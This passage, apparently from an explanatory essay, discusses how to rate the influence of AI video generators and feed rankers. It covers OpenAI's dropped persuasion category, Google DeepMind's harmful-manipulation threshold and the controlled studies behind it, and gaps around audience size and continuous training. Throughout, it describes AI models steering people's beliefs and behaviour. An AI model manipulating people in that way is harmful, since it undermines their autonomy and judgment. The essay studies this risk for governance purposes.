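The example also suggests that raters should look first at changes to the largest feeds. If the feed with two billion viewers moved from arrangement 1 to arrangement 4, its score would rise by two billion weighted hours, compared with ten million for a feed with ten million viewers. By this measure, a new generator inside Instagram would deserve more attention than a new app like Sora, even if the app attracted more press coverage.

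A single total still hides some important risks. An hour of bread videos counts the same as an hour of election news. The total also gives little weight to rare but serious harm, such as a sexualised image of a real woman that only fifty people see. Raters would therefore need to look at the separate entries as well as the total, and review the kinds of content a generator can make.

### How developers rate manipulation

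Some AI developers have tried to rate influence more directly by setting thresholds for how well a model can persuade or manipulate people. OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models. The other three tracked categories were cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. Each of the four had a scale from "low" to "critical".

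According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, a model reached "critical" for persuasion only if it could create content strong enough to convince almost anyone to act on certain beliefs. Under this wording, a generator could reach the threshold but a ranker couldn't, however well it chose from persuasive videos that people had made.

OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company concluded that persuasion didn't meet these criteria and that many of the problems it raised needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI would handle them through its rules for model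 behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its tools, and investigations of misuse.

The criteria suit weapons better than feeds. If a feed made two billion people slightly more hostile to their political opponents over five years, the effect could matter a great deal without being immediate or causing a countable number of deaths. Thezvi found OpenAI's reasoning unconvincing and argued that society's need to respond doesn't excuse the company from acting. But a framework built to stop catastrophes may work better if it stays narrow, provided somebody else deals with the slower harms. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or cover it in its rules for developing and using models.

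OpenAI still addresses the subject in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes harmful manipulation among its risk tiers, alongside cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The company was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), so that framework's categories may change again.

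In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a threshold for harmful manipulation. In the current version, a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and could thereby cause severe harm. The company calls it exploratory and expects to revise it.

Google DeepMind (2026) tests models in controlled studies with people. Researchers measure participants' attitudes, then randomly assign each participant to a comparison group without AI, a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or a model without such instructions. Afterwards, they measure attitudes again and check for changes in behaviour. The studies cover both how well manipulation works and how readily a model attempts it. These results could replace some of the guesswork in the weights of a supplemented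 score, because they estimate the effect on each person.

The threshold fits a feed poorly in other ways. Google DeepMind treats harmful manipulation as a form of misuse, in which a "threat actor" exploits a model's abilities. A platform that trains its own generator to keep people watching isn't an obvious threat actor, and it may not intend to change anyone's beliefs. The threshold also concerns what happens "over the course of interactions with the model". That describes a conversation better than a series of videos, although arrangement 4 has some back and forth.

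Google DeepMind considers the scale of a deployment when it assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, but only for models that have reached a threshold. A model just below every threshold counts as acceptable under this framework, whether it makes videos for a thousand people or a billion. The company's other safety policies might cover such a product, but the manipulation threshold doesn't depend on audience size.

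Timing is also a problem for arrangement 4. Google DeepMind checks for important changes in a model's abilities when a round of additional training ends. A generator that learns from viewers every day may have no clear end to its training, so an assessor would have to decide how many updates can pass before the last test no longer applies.
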